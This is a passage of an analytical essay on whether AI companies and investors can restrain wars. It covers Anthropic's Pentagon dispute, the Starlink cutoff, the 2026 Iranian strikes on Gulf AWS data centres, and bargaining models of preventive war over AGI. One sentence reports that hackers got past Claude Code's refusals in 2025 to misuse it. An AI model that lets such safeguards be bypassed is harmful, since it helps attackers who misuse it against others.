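This is one of the few known cases in which a private supplier stopped an attack. Ukraine needed an answer within hours and had no other suitable network. But Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with naval drones again in late October, and later attacks helped drive much of the fleet away from Crimea. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests, but does not prove, that Musk had overestimated the danger. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink services in Ukraine under its own contract with SpaceX.

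Microsoft had less effect when it withdrew services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel, and there is little sign that the withdrawal changed what the Israeli military did.

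### Employees

Microsoft employees had protested against the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year before that decision, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The newspaper investigation probably mattered more than the protests, since Microsoft ordered a new review within days of its publication.

Employees usually have to change their employer's policy before government officials notice them. An executive may give in to their demands for fear of losing researchers who are hard to replace. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers influence relations between states because of what they build and how much companies need them. Her best example is from 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google did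 not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Reis acknowledges that employees now seem to resist military work less, and later events at Google support this. The company fired about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

OpenAI's staff had a small success in the Anthropic dispute. After criticism from employees and the public, OpenAI added clearer language on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract within days. This may have been easier because OpenAI had just signed the contract and wanted to show its safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Stopping a war would be harder, because employees at several companies would need to act together before the government could switch suppliers.

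### What governments can do in return

The ban on Anthropic extends beyond the company's own Pentagon contracts, because other defence contractors may have to remove Claude from their military work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the same law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military says it needs. Most frontier developers restrict how their models are used, so this threat could make them more cautious about signing military contracts or setting limits in them.

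The Defense Production Act of 1950 could be even more powerful. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic but never did. It is unclear whether the law could force a developer to drop restrictions from a contract, and even less clear whether it could force one to retrain a model. A chipmaker would have a weaker case for refusing, since the law clearly covers orders for physical goods.

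Export licences let a government decide which foreign customers a company may serve. Nvidia needs permission for its most valuable Chinese sales, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, whatever its own views on Taiwan. In November 2026, Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls.

Governments can also restrict who invests in a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase and can press investors to sell what they already own. In 2023 the Biden administration made the Saudi fund Prosperity7 sell its shares in Rain, an American AI chip company. A foreign shareholder that might have argued for peace can therefore lose its stake before a crisis begins.

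Nationalisation would give a government the most control over an AI company. The US government ran the country's railways during the First World War, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government now sometimes buys a stake instead, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10 per cent of Intel. Taking over an AI developer might not work well if its researchers left, which gives developers some protection. But Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, and a company that expects one may do what officials want without it.

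Most of these powers are easier to use against one company than against a whole industry. If every frontier developer had rejected the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth could not have threatened to turn to Anthropic's competitors instead.

### Chinese companies and Beijing

The Chinese government can stop a company's plans even after the company has moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the AI company Manus, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chinese officials opened a review in January, and the *Financial Times* reported in March that they had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April Beijing blocked the purchase and told the companies to undo it, even though Manus's investors included Tencent, one of the most valuable companies in China.

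What happened to the H200s in Hong Kong is further evidence. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all had American permission to buy the chips and needed more computing power, but their own government kept most of them out to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Several companies did obtain about 10,000, which suggests that officials make exceptions. But executives are careful about whom they criticise. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, complaining that the American rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China".

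Chinese technology companies have good reason to be careful about criticising their government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Days later officials stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

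Investors have still changed some Chinese policies. In December 2023 a regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and Tencent and its competitor NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value. Within weeks the proposal had disappeared from the regulator's website, and Reuters reported that the government had removed an official responsible for it. But the leadership had little reason to defend a rule about video games. It can also soften a market fall by having state funds buy shares, as they did in April 2025.

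Chinese companies are therefore unlikely to stop their government from attacking Taiwan once its leaders have decided to. They may have some influence earlier, while officials are still assessing the consequences of an attack. Huawei and Alibaba know better than any ministry how long they could operate without foreign chips and equipment, and an honest estimate might persuade leaders to wait. Because this influence comes from providing information the government wants, companies lose it if their executives are afraid to report bad news. Their influence also shrinks as China makes more of its own chips.

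### Should a company be able to stop a military operation?

Even people who want fewer wars may not want companies to prevent them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, backed the Pentagon in court. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that only officials who answer to the president and to voters should decide how the country fights its wars. Voters can't remove Musk as they can a president. He also has business interests in many countries, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether these interests affect his judgement.

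A supplier's refusal can also get people killed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. Refusal can also protect the side that started the war, as Musk's decision in 2022 protected Russia's fleet after Russia had invaded Ukraine. If American companies could hold back their government while Chinese companies could not, the result might be the one-sided restraint that Papayoanou warned about.

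Judge Lin answered the accountability objection when she first blocked the ban in March 2026. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A supplier that states its terms in advance leaves the government free to buy from someone else. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned that developers will be less willing to set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

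This is a good defence of Anthropic, which negotiated openly and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. It works less well for Musk, because Ukraine had no other supplier when he refused. A refusal is easiest to defend when the government can easily replace the company, but then it probably won't prevent anything. A company that the government could not replace might stop a war, but voters would have no say in how it used that power.

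## Dual-use AI and the data centres struck in the 2026 Iran war

An army and a bank can rent the same AI model from the same data centre. Most frontier AI is now dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Kant and Angell were thinking of ordinary commerce when they wrote about trade and peace. If the goods also strengthen the buyer's army, the seller's government has a reason to stop the trade, and the buyer's enemies have a reason to attack the seller's property. By the end of 2026, AI companies had faced both blocked sales and attacks on their property.

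### Trade that arms the buyer

The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that all trade has a military effect, because a country that grows richer can afford a bigger army. She therefore expected governments to trade more freely with allies than with rivals. The effect is slow and small for wine or furniture, but an AI chip can go straight into a military data centre.

Fearon's bargaining model can include this effect. Suppose country A and country B dispute a territory worth 1, and A would earn 0.03 by selling chips to B. The chips would also raise B's chance of winning a war by 0.05. The settlement each side will accept depends on how it would do in a war, so the sales would reduce what A can expect from any bargain by about 0.05. Because A would lose more than it earned, it bans the sales, which leaves both countries with less commerce to lose by fighting.

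If the territory were worth only a quarter as much to A, the same profits would count as 0.12 and A would keep selling. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that dual use ends trade mainly between governments quarrelling over something they value highly, which are the governments that most need restraining. But if B can get similar chips elsewhere, a ban would cost A its profits and hardly weaken B, which is close to Jensen Huang's argument for selling to China.

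Frontier models' skill at finding software flaws raises the same problem. A bank with access to Anthropic's Mythos can find and repair a weakness in its own systems, but an intelligence agency that found the same weakness could use it to break in. Finding the weakness takes nearly the same work in either case, so a developer can't easily sell a model for defence alone. It can choose its customers carefully and train the model to refuse some requests, but people get around such limits, as the hackers who misused Claude Code did in 2025.

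Washington therefore has reason to treat such a model more like a weapon than office software. By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing against an export control on its models. A foreign bank that loses access to those models has one less reason to want its government to stay on good terms with the United States.

A government that depends on a model may also see its developer as a national asset. The government may decide who can buy from the developer or own it, or reject the developer's limits on military use, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The developer may fear war as much as before, but it can't oppose one as freely, and foreign governments have little reason to see it as neutral.

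Dual use also exposes a company's buildings to attack. Under the laws of war, an armed force may attack a building that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A data centre that runs an army's software could make such a contribution even if most of its customers are banks and shops. The military advantage is harder to judge, because a cloud company may be able to move the army's work to another building quickly. An attack would then mainly hurt civilian customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere.

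Attackers can seldom tell from outside whom a data centre serves. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, said in a CNN report that data centres "don't carry a sticker" to show that they handle military data (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Egypt Independent, 2026).

### Shared vulnerability

Dual-use AI might also make governments more careful. If models can quickly find flaws in the software that runs banks, ports and power grids, both sides in a dispute could lose a great deal from an exchange of cyberattacks. The political scientist Joseph Nye called a related idea entanglement, where a state holds back because attacking its rival would also hurt its own economy. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft.

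But the Russian hackers released it anyway. Fear of retaliation also depends on each side being able to tell who attacked it and strike back. If one country used AI to fix its software much sooner than its rival, it would have less to fear and might become bolder.

The argument is probably right about an all-out cyberattack between the United States and China, both of which have large digital economies. It is less convincing about espionage and smaller intrusions, which both countries already carry out. Investors also have no special role in it, because a government fears for its power grid no matter who owns it.

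### The Gulf's bet on American AI

In May 2025 President Trump toured the Gulf states and secured more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. In Abu Dhabi he attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest such project outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest of the campus was still only planned in October 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

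By early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed roughly $2.5 trillion to American-linked technology, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Far less had become working data centres. The property consultancy Knight Frank estimates that the Middle East had 1.6 gigawatts of operating capacity in August 2026, about 3 per cent of the world's, with another 13.8 gigawatts in planning. Iran's Mehr News Agency cites these figures in *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ؛ چالش تازه کشورهای حاشیه خلیج فارس*, a report on AI infrastructure.

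The American chips came with political conditions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 and the Saudi company Humain also had to phase out Huawei equipment. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) compares this to a loyalty test.

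These conditions may have made the data centres less safe. Iran sells most of its oil to China and might have hesitated to bomb buildings full of Chinese equipment or partly owned by Chinese companies. This is speculation, but the conditions did reduce China's stake in the data centres, and China has some influence in Tehran.

### The strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by striking Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade.

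Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The damage to AWS there and in Bahrain disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The table lists the main attacks on data centres during the war.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Damage |
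|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS data centres in the UAE | Direct drone hits, with fires and power cuts |
| Early March | AWS data centre in Bahrain | Damage from a drone strike nearby |
| April | AWS in Bahrain | A second disruption within about a month |
| 21 July | AWS in Bahrain | Extensive damage, visible in satellite images |
| By early August | An Iranian data centre | American strike, extent of damage unclear |

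Atalan, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, adds that shrapnel from an intercepted weapon caused limited damage to an Oracle building in Dubai. According to Kahn, the March strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. But Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Russia and Ukraine treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war. The Gulf strikes seem to have been the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's services, as Soliman notes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026).

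Fighting was intermittent after the spring. A ceasefire in April stopped the first round, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East*. In June the two governments signed a 14-point agreement, but it soon broke down after Iran fired on tankers that it accused of violating the terms, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports that at the end of that month they agreed to stop attacking each other and meet again. Three weeks later Iran hit AWS in Bahrain again and claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

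The CNN report describes the American strike on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's attacks. Much less is known about this strike than about those on Amazon. If Washington chose the building because it was a data centre, American companies will find it harder to argue that their own should not be attacked.

### Why Iran chose these companies

Iran said it struck the data centres because American technology companies serve the American military. After the March strikes, the Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, though an attacker should know this before striking. After the July strike, Iran said more definitely that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

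There is some truth in the accusation. Amazon has a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, and news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. CSIS goes further, saying that the AWS infrastructure hosting Gulf banks was processing targeting data at the same time. Kahn, who is more cautious, wrote in March that nobody knew whether the strikes had affected American military work. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough to establish what a specific data centre in Bahrain was being used for on a given night.

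Iran also defined service to the military very broadly. Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026) reported that in March Iran threatened Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, although Nvidia and IBM have no part in the Pentagon's cloud contract. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, published one list of 29 sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, and another of 18 companies, all American except G42 and one other.

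Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* sets out in general terms the Iranian argument that a data centre serving both an economy and an army has lost its civilian immunity. The laws of war don't go that far, because the attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians. But a company can't rely on Iran to apply those laws carefully, and it can't easily prove that a data centre does no military work without revealing who its customers are.

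In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. Being near the base may give the site better air defences, but it also draws more missiles to the area.

### What the damage cost

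By September, AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. In Bahrain, it had no way left to recover data that customers hadn't moved before the region went offline, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Losing that data could be worse for a bank or a hospital than losing the data centre itself.

Some customers looked for safer places. Atalan reports that Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks. Insurance became more expensive and sometimes hard to get. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers weren't comfortable taking on certain risks, and that some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead.

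The UAE began to redesign its 5-gigawatt campus. Six people described the plans to Reuters, in a report The Straits Times published in September. A network of data centres would probably replace the single 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi, with some centres underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. The design would include interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and the first gigawatt is going ahead with some added protection.

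A dispersed network would be harder to destroy but more expensive. The National points out that each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Training a large model also works best when the chips are close together, so splitting them up can reduce performance.

Soliman thinks the Gulf can defend its data centres. By 6 May, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles in the war, and about 5 per cent of the drones and 7 per cent of the missiles had got through. That is a good defence for a country, but not good enough for a data centre. If ten drones attacked a data centre and each had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be about 40 per cent. A single hit might take the data centre offline by destroying some of its outdoor cooling units.

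American companies carried only part of this risk. Soliman notes that in many of the agreements, the Gulf states provide the capital and the hyperscalers build and run the facilities. This arrangement made it easier for American companies to invest but also reduced what they would lose in a war.

### Who tried to stop the war

Gulf governments had the most obvious reasons to prevent the war, which put their own cities in danger. According to Responsible Statecraft, they had privately signalled concerns about a war, but CSIS says Washington did not meaningfully consult them before the strikes began. They had little influence over the decision even though they had pledged trillions of dollars to the American economy.

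They have since worked to end the war. In November Egypt, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were trying to revive negotiations in close contact with Qatar, according to The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026). Qatar's prime minister met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington that month. But Trump had already told Vance he didn't need a deal with Iran, according to *Вашингтон и Доха търсят изход от задънената улица в преговорите с Иран* on the Bulgarian site Actualno. At the end of November Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said the two sides were exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

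This diplomacy may have limited the fighting, since mediators helped bring about the brief June agreement. But AI was only a small part of the reason for it, and Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt would have wanted peace even without any AI data centres. Goldman Sachs projected that a prolonged conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by up to 14 per cent each. Iranian strikes stopped Qatar's production of liquefied natural gas, and Egypt's foreign minister said that the Suez Canal had lost $20 billion in revenue.

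Some of the Gulf's AI investors are also its rulers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so he needed to persuade the US government rather than his own.

Soliman found in May that American technology companies had said little publicly about their future plans in the region, and in October Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia either declined to comment to EnterpriseAM or did not reply. When companies did speak, they mostly tried to reassure customers. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in April that his company remained "extremely bullish" about its partnerships in the Middle East. Executives may have told the White House something different in private, but if so, it did not prevent the attack or end the blockade. Their public optimism can't have helped, because it suggested that they could keep doing business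 despite the war.

Iran also tried to use investors to put pressure on AI companies. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, warned Gulf governments and funds not to give money, equity, land or energy to AI companies that assist military aggression, according to Mehr News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*. The warning doesn't seem to have worked. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI on 2 November.

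### AI investment as a hostage

In a CNN interview published on 29 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American companies' data centres in the region if Trump resumed the war. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929.

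The threat seems designed to make a new American attack more economically and politically damaging for the United States, according to *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026). If it worked, AI investment would restrain Washington after all, because an attack would put that investment at risk. Iran would also have a reason to hold back, because once it destroys a data centre, it can no longer use the threat of destroying it. This might help explain why Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April instead of attacking it, although an unfinished data centre near a defended air base is also a poor target.

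Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do so much damage. Stephen N R cites the International Energy Agency's expectation that the United States will have about half of the global data-centre market by 2030, so most of the American industry would be out of Iran's reach. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to CNN also doubted that such attacks could cause an economic collapse, but thought the Gulf countries might suffer considerable financial damage. Threatening the data centres would then give Iran little leverage over Washington, because the losses would fall mainly on others.

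As of early December, the United States was still blockading Iran, and the war had not returned to full scale despite occasional strikes. This can't be credited to Rezaei's threat. Trump had said earlier in November that he was highly unlikely to need to resume the war, and his party had just lost seats in midterm elections, losses that Vance blamed on the war. The White House was probably more worried about voters angry over fuel prices than about a threat to servers in Abu Dhabi.

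### Did the strikes fail?

Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to frighten investors away from the Gulf. The region still has cheap energy and governments that can wait decades for a return. It is also much closer to users in South Asia than the United States is, so its data centres can respond to them faster. Later events mostly support him. Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. Humain signed a preliminary deal with its first large foreign customer, the cloud company Nebius, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

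Steffen Hertog, an expert on the Gulf economies, told *The New York Times* in March that most investors outside the energy industry, including American technology companies, had "underpriced risk" before the war. AWS, for example, had designed its physical security mainly to keep intruders out, and CSIS says that companies now face questions about war insurance that nobody was asking in January. Meta paused work on an undersea cable through the Gulf. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new investment there.

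Hertog and Soliman can both be right, since investors may have ignored the danger of war and then decided that the Gulf was still worth investing in. But neither view encourages the hope that commerce will prevent wars. Companies that left war out of their calculations had no more reason to work against it than the investors who think Taiwan is "too big to fail". And if the Gulf's AI plans can survive repeated strikes, a war costs their owners less than one would expect from the size of the pledges, so the prospect of war should restrain governments less.

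The war may partly correct the first problem. Insurers will charge more to cover data centres after the strikes, so owners will pay for political tension every year rather than only after an attack. That gives them a steadier reason to care about diplomacy. But moving data centres underground or to India would also reduce premiums, and a company can do that without trying to influence any government.

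### What the war can tell us about the United States and China

The attack of 28 February is evidence against a simple version of the capitalist peace, in which a government avoids war wherever its companies have invested heavily. Washington had promoted the Gulf's AI projects, yet it attacked Iran about nine months after Trump's tour. Investments were at stake, and the Gulf governments, at least, seem to have preferred peace, but they had too little influence over Washington's decision to prevent the attack.

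The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the stake were larger. The region had only about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and American companies could serve many of their customers from elsewhere. Washington may also have expected air defences to protect the data centres there, or cared much more about Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran had even less reason to spare the data centres. Sanctions had kept American technology companies out of Iran for decades, and it had almost no share in the Gulf's AI projects. In the bargaining model, its commercial loss from destroying the AI industry was therefore close to zero.

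Unlike Iran, China has its own large AI companies, which still depend partly on foreign chips, and Bloomberg's estimates suggest that it would lose more than the United States in a war over Taiwan. American companies would also have stronger reasons to lobby than they had in February, because they can replace a data centre in Bahrain much more easily than TSMC's factories. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a president could not expect the damage to fall mainly on other people's territory. These differences make restraint more likely than it was with Iran, but we can't infer how much more likely from a war between such unequal opponents as the United States and Iran.

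Data centres would probably also be treated as targets in a war between the United States and China. Both countries' armed forces rely on commercial technology companies, and either could attack the other's computing even if it were not trying to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeded. If an American cloud company ran military software in Japan, China could justify attacking its data centres with the same argument Iran used in Bahrain. The company could rebut that argument better if it kept its military work in separate buildings.

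## How fast AI progress shortens the time for restraint

A company can prevent a war only if it changes a government's decision before the fighting starts. Fast progress in AI makes this harder. A government may attack because it expects AI to make its rival much stronger within a few years. A crisis can also develop faster than any company can lobby. AI agents that a company is still testing may cause such a crisis.

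### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

The German generals who feared Russia's new railways in 1914 faced what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Germany, but no court or police force could have held it to the promise.

Powell works out when such a problem leads to war. In his model, a rising state and a declining state share a stream of benefits worth 1 each year. The rising state would win the whole stream with probability p if they fought now, and with probability p + Δ if they fought next year or later. War destroys a fraction d of the stream, and leaders value next year's benefits at δ times this year's, where δ is slightly below 1.

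If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, the most it can take this year is everything. From next year it has to leave the rising state at least (p + Δ)(1 − d), because the rising state could get that much by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks now if

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

For a leader who cares about the future almost as much as the present, this simplifies to

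Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is the cost of fighting.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the benefits, so d = 0.2. The declining state attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If commercial losses raise d to 0.4, it attacks only if it expects a rise of more than about 67 points. An expected rise of 40 points would therefore cause a war in the first case but not in the second.

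Which leader cares about the commercial losses also matters. The table shows the declining state's yearly share of the benefits, assuming that the two states are equally strong today and that the rising state's chance of winning will soon reach 0.9. War destroys 0.2 of the benefits, and a leader who cares about commerce counts a further loss of 0.2.

| Who counts the commercial loss | Attacking now | Waiting | Result |
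|---|---|---|---|
| Neither leader | 0.40 | 0.28 | Attack |
| Only the declining state's leader | 0.30 | 0.28 | Attack |
| Only the rising state's leader | 0.40 | 0.46 | No attack |
| Both leaders | 0.30 | 0.46 | No attack |

A rising state that fears commercial losses will be less willing to fight later, so its rival has less to fear from waiting. If AI were about to let the United States overtake China militarily, American companies with influence in Washington would do more to prevent a Chinese attack than Chinese companies with influence in Beijing would. One-sided restraint, which Papayoanou saw as a weakness in bargaining, would help keep the peace here, but only if Beijing believed that Washington would be restrained.

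To restrain a leader, commercial losses also have to last. War in Powell's model permanently destroys part of the benefits, but Amazon can rebuild a data centre in a few years, and a leader who thinks in decades may consider that a minor loss. If the rising state will soon be certain to win without losing anything, waiting leaves the declining state with almost nothing. The declining state would then do better to fight now, whatever its companies lose, as long as it has some chance of winning something.

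The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the rise is again 40 points, there are no commercial losses, and the declining state's leader values next year's benefits 10 per cent less than this year's. If the rise takes one year, attacking is worth 4.0 years of the full benefits and waiting about 3.5, so the leader attacks. If it takes ten years in equal steps, waiting is worth 6.0, so the leader waits. The declining state can demand large concessions in the early years, and the rising state accepts them because it expects to do better later. The numbers are invented, but they show how a change in power that is dangerous over one year can be safe if it is spread over ten.

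Economic growth has seldom shifted power that quickly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI could be an exception. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

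### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The worst case for a declining state is a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let that rival impose its will on everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual reasons for expecting AI to provide one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at every kind of mental work, could do most jobs. The economy and technology of the state that owned it would then advance much faster than anyone else's, and that state could turn its lead into military superiority. If AI also sped up AI research, rivals might have very little time to catch up.

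Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate everyone else. But they count preventive war among the race's main dangers, particularly if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

Fearon has since argued, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind in AI. To overcome them, the leading state would have to destroy all its rival's weapons in a single attack or stop almost every one from arriving. Such an attack would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work the first time, with no chance to rehearse the attack. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems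 from outside networks, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which no major power can safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the United States' population. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. He also expects delays between an AI system's ideas and their military use, because factories have to produce new weapons and armies have to learn to use them. These delays would slow the shift in power and so make it less dangerous.

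Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They think people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is convincing for any AI that resembles today's, but weaker for superintelligence, which he says nobody can usefully define.

A government could also start a war over an advantage that its rival was never going to get. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. AI companies influence those beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Amodei's forecast that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Such forecasts help companies raise money, but they can also influence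 what officials in Beijing believe about AI.

Companies may also be making China look more threatening to Americans. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American sources. Much of the lobbying that promotes this story comes from the technology industry. A developer that seeks support at home by exaggerating the race may therefore make an attack on its own data centres more likely.

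### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI might tempt states to go to war. A later version of their RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

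This is plausible, since a state that already has AGI would have more reason to expect an attack to succeed. It would also weaken commercial restraint, because destroying a foreign competitor could benefit some of the attacking state's own AI companies, provided they didn't lose their chip supply.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's project, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous, especially when the activity inside them looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

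China may also prefer to let American companies make the first breakthroughs and then copy them. Mueller notes that an attack would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy research that China hoped to steal. Espionage would give Beijing a stake in the survival of American laboratories even without trade or investment.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. RAND's conclusion seems better supported for now, since a leader would have to be confident about a rival's future AI to accept the certain losses from attacking. The risk of war would increase if AI began to produce sudden military gains that a rival could see.

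### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

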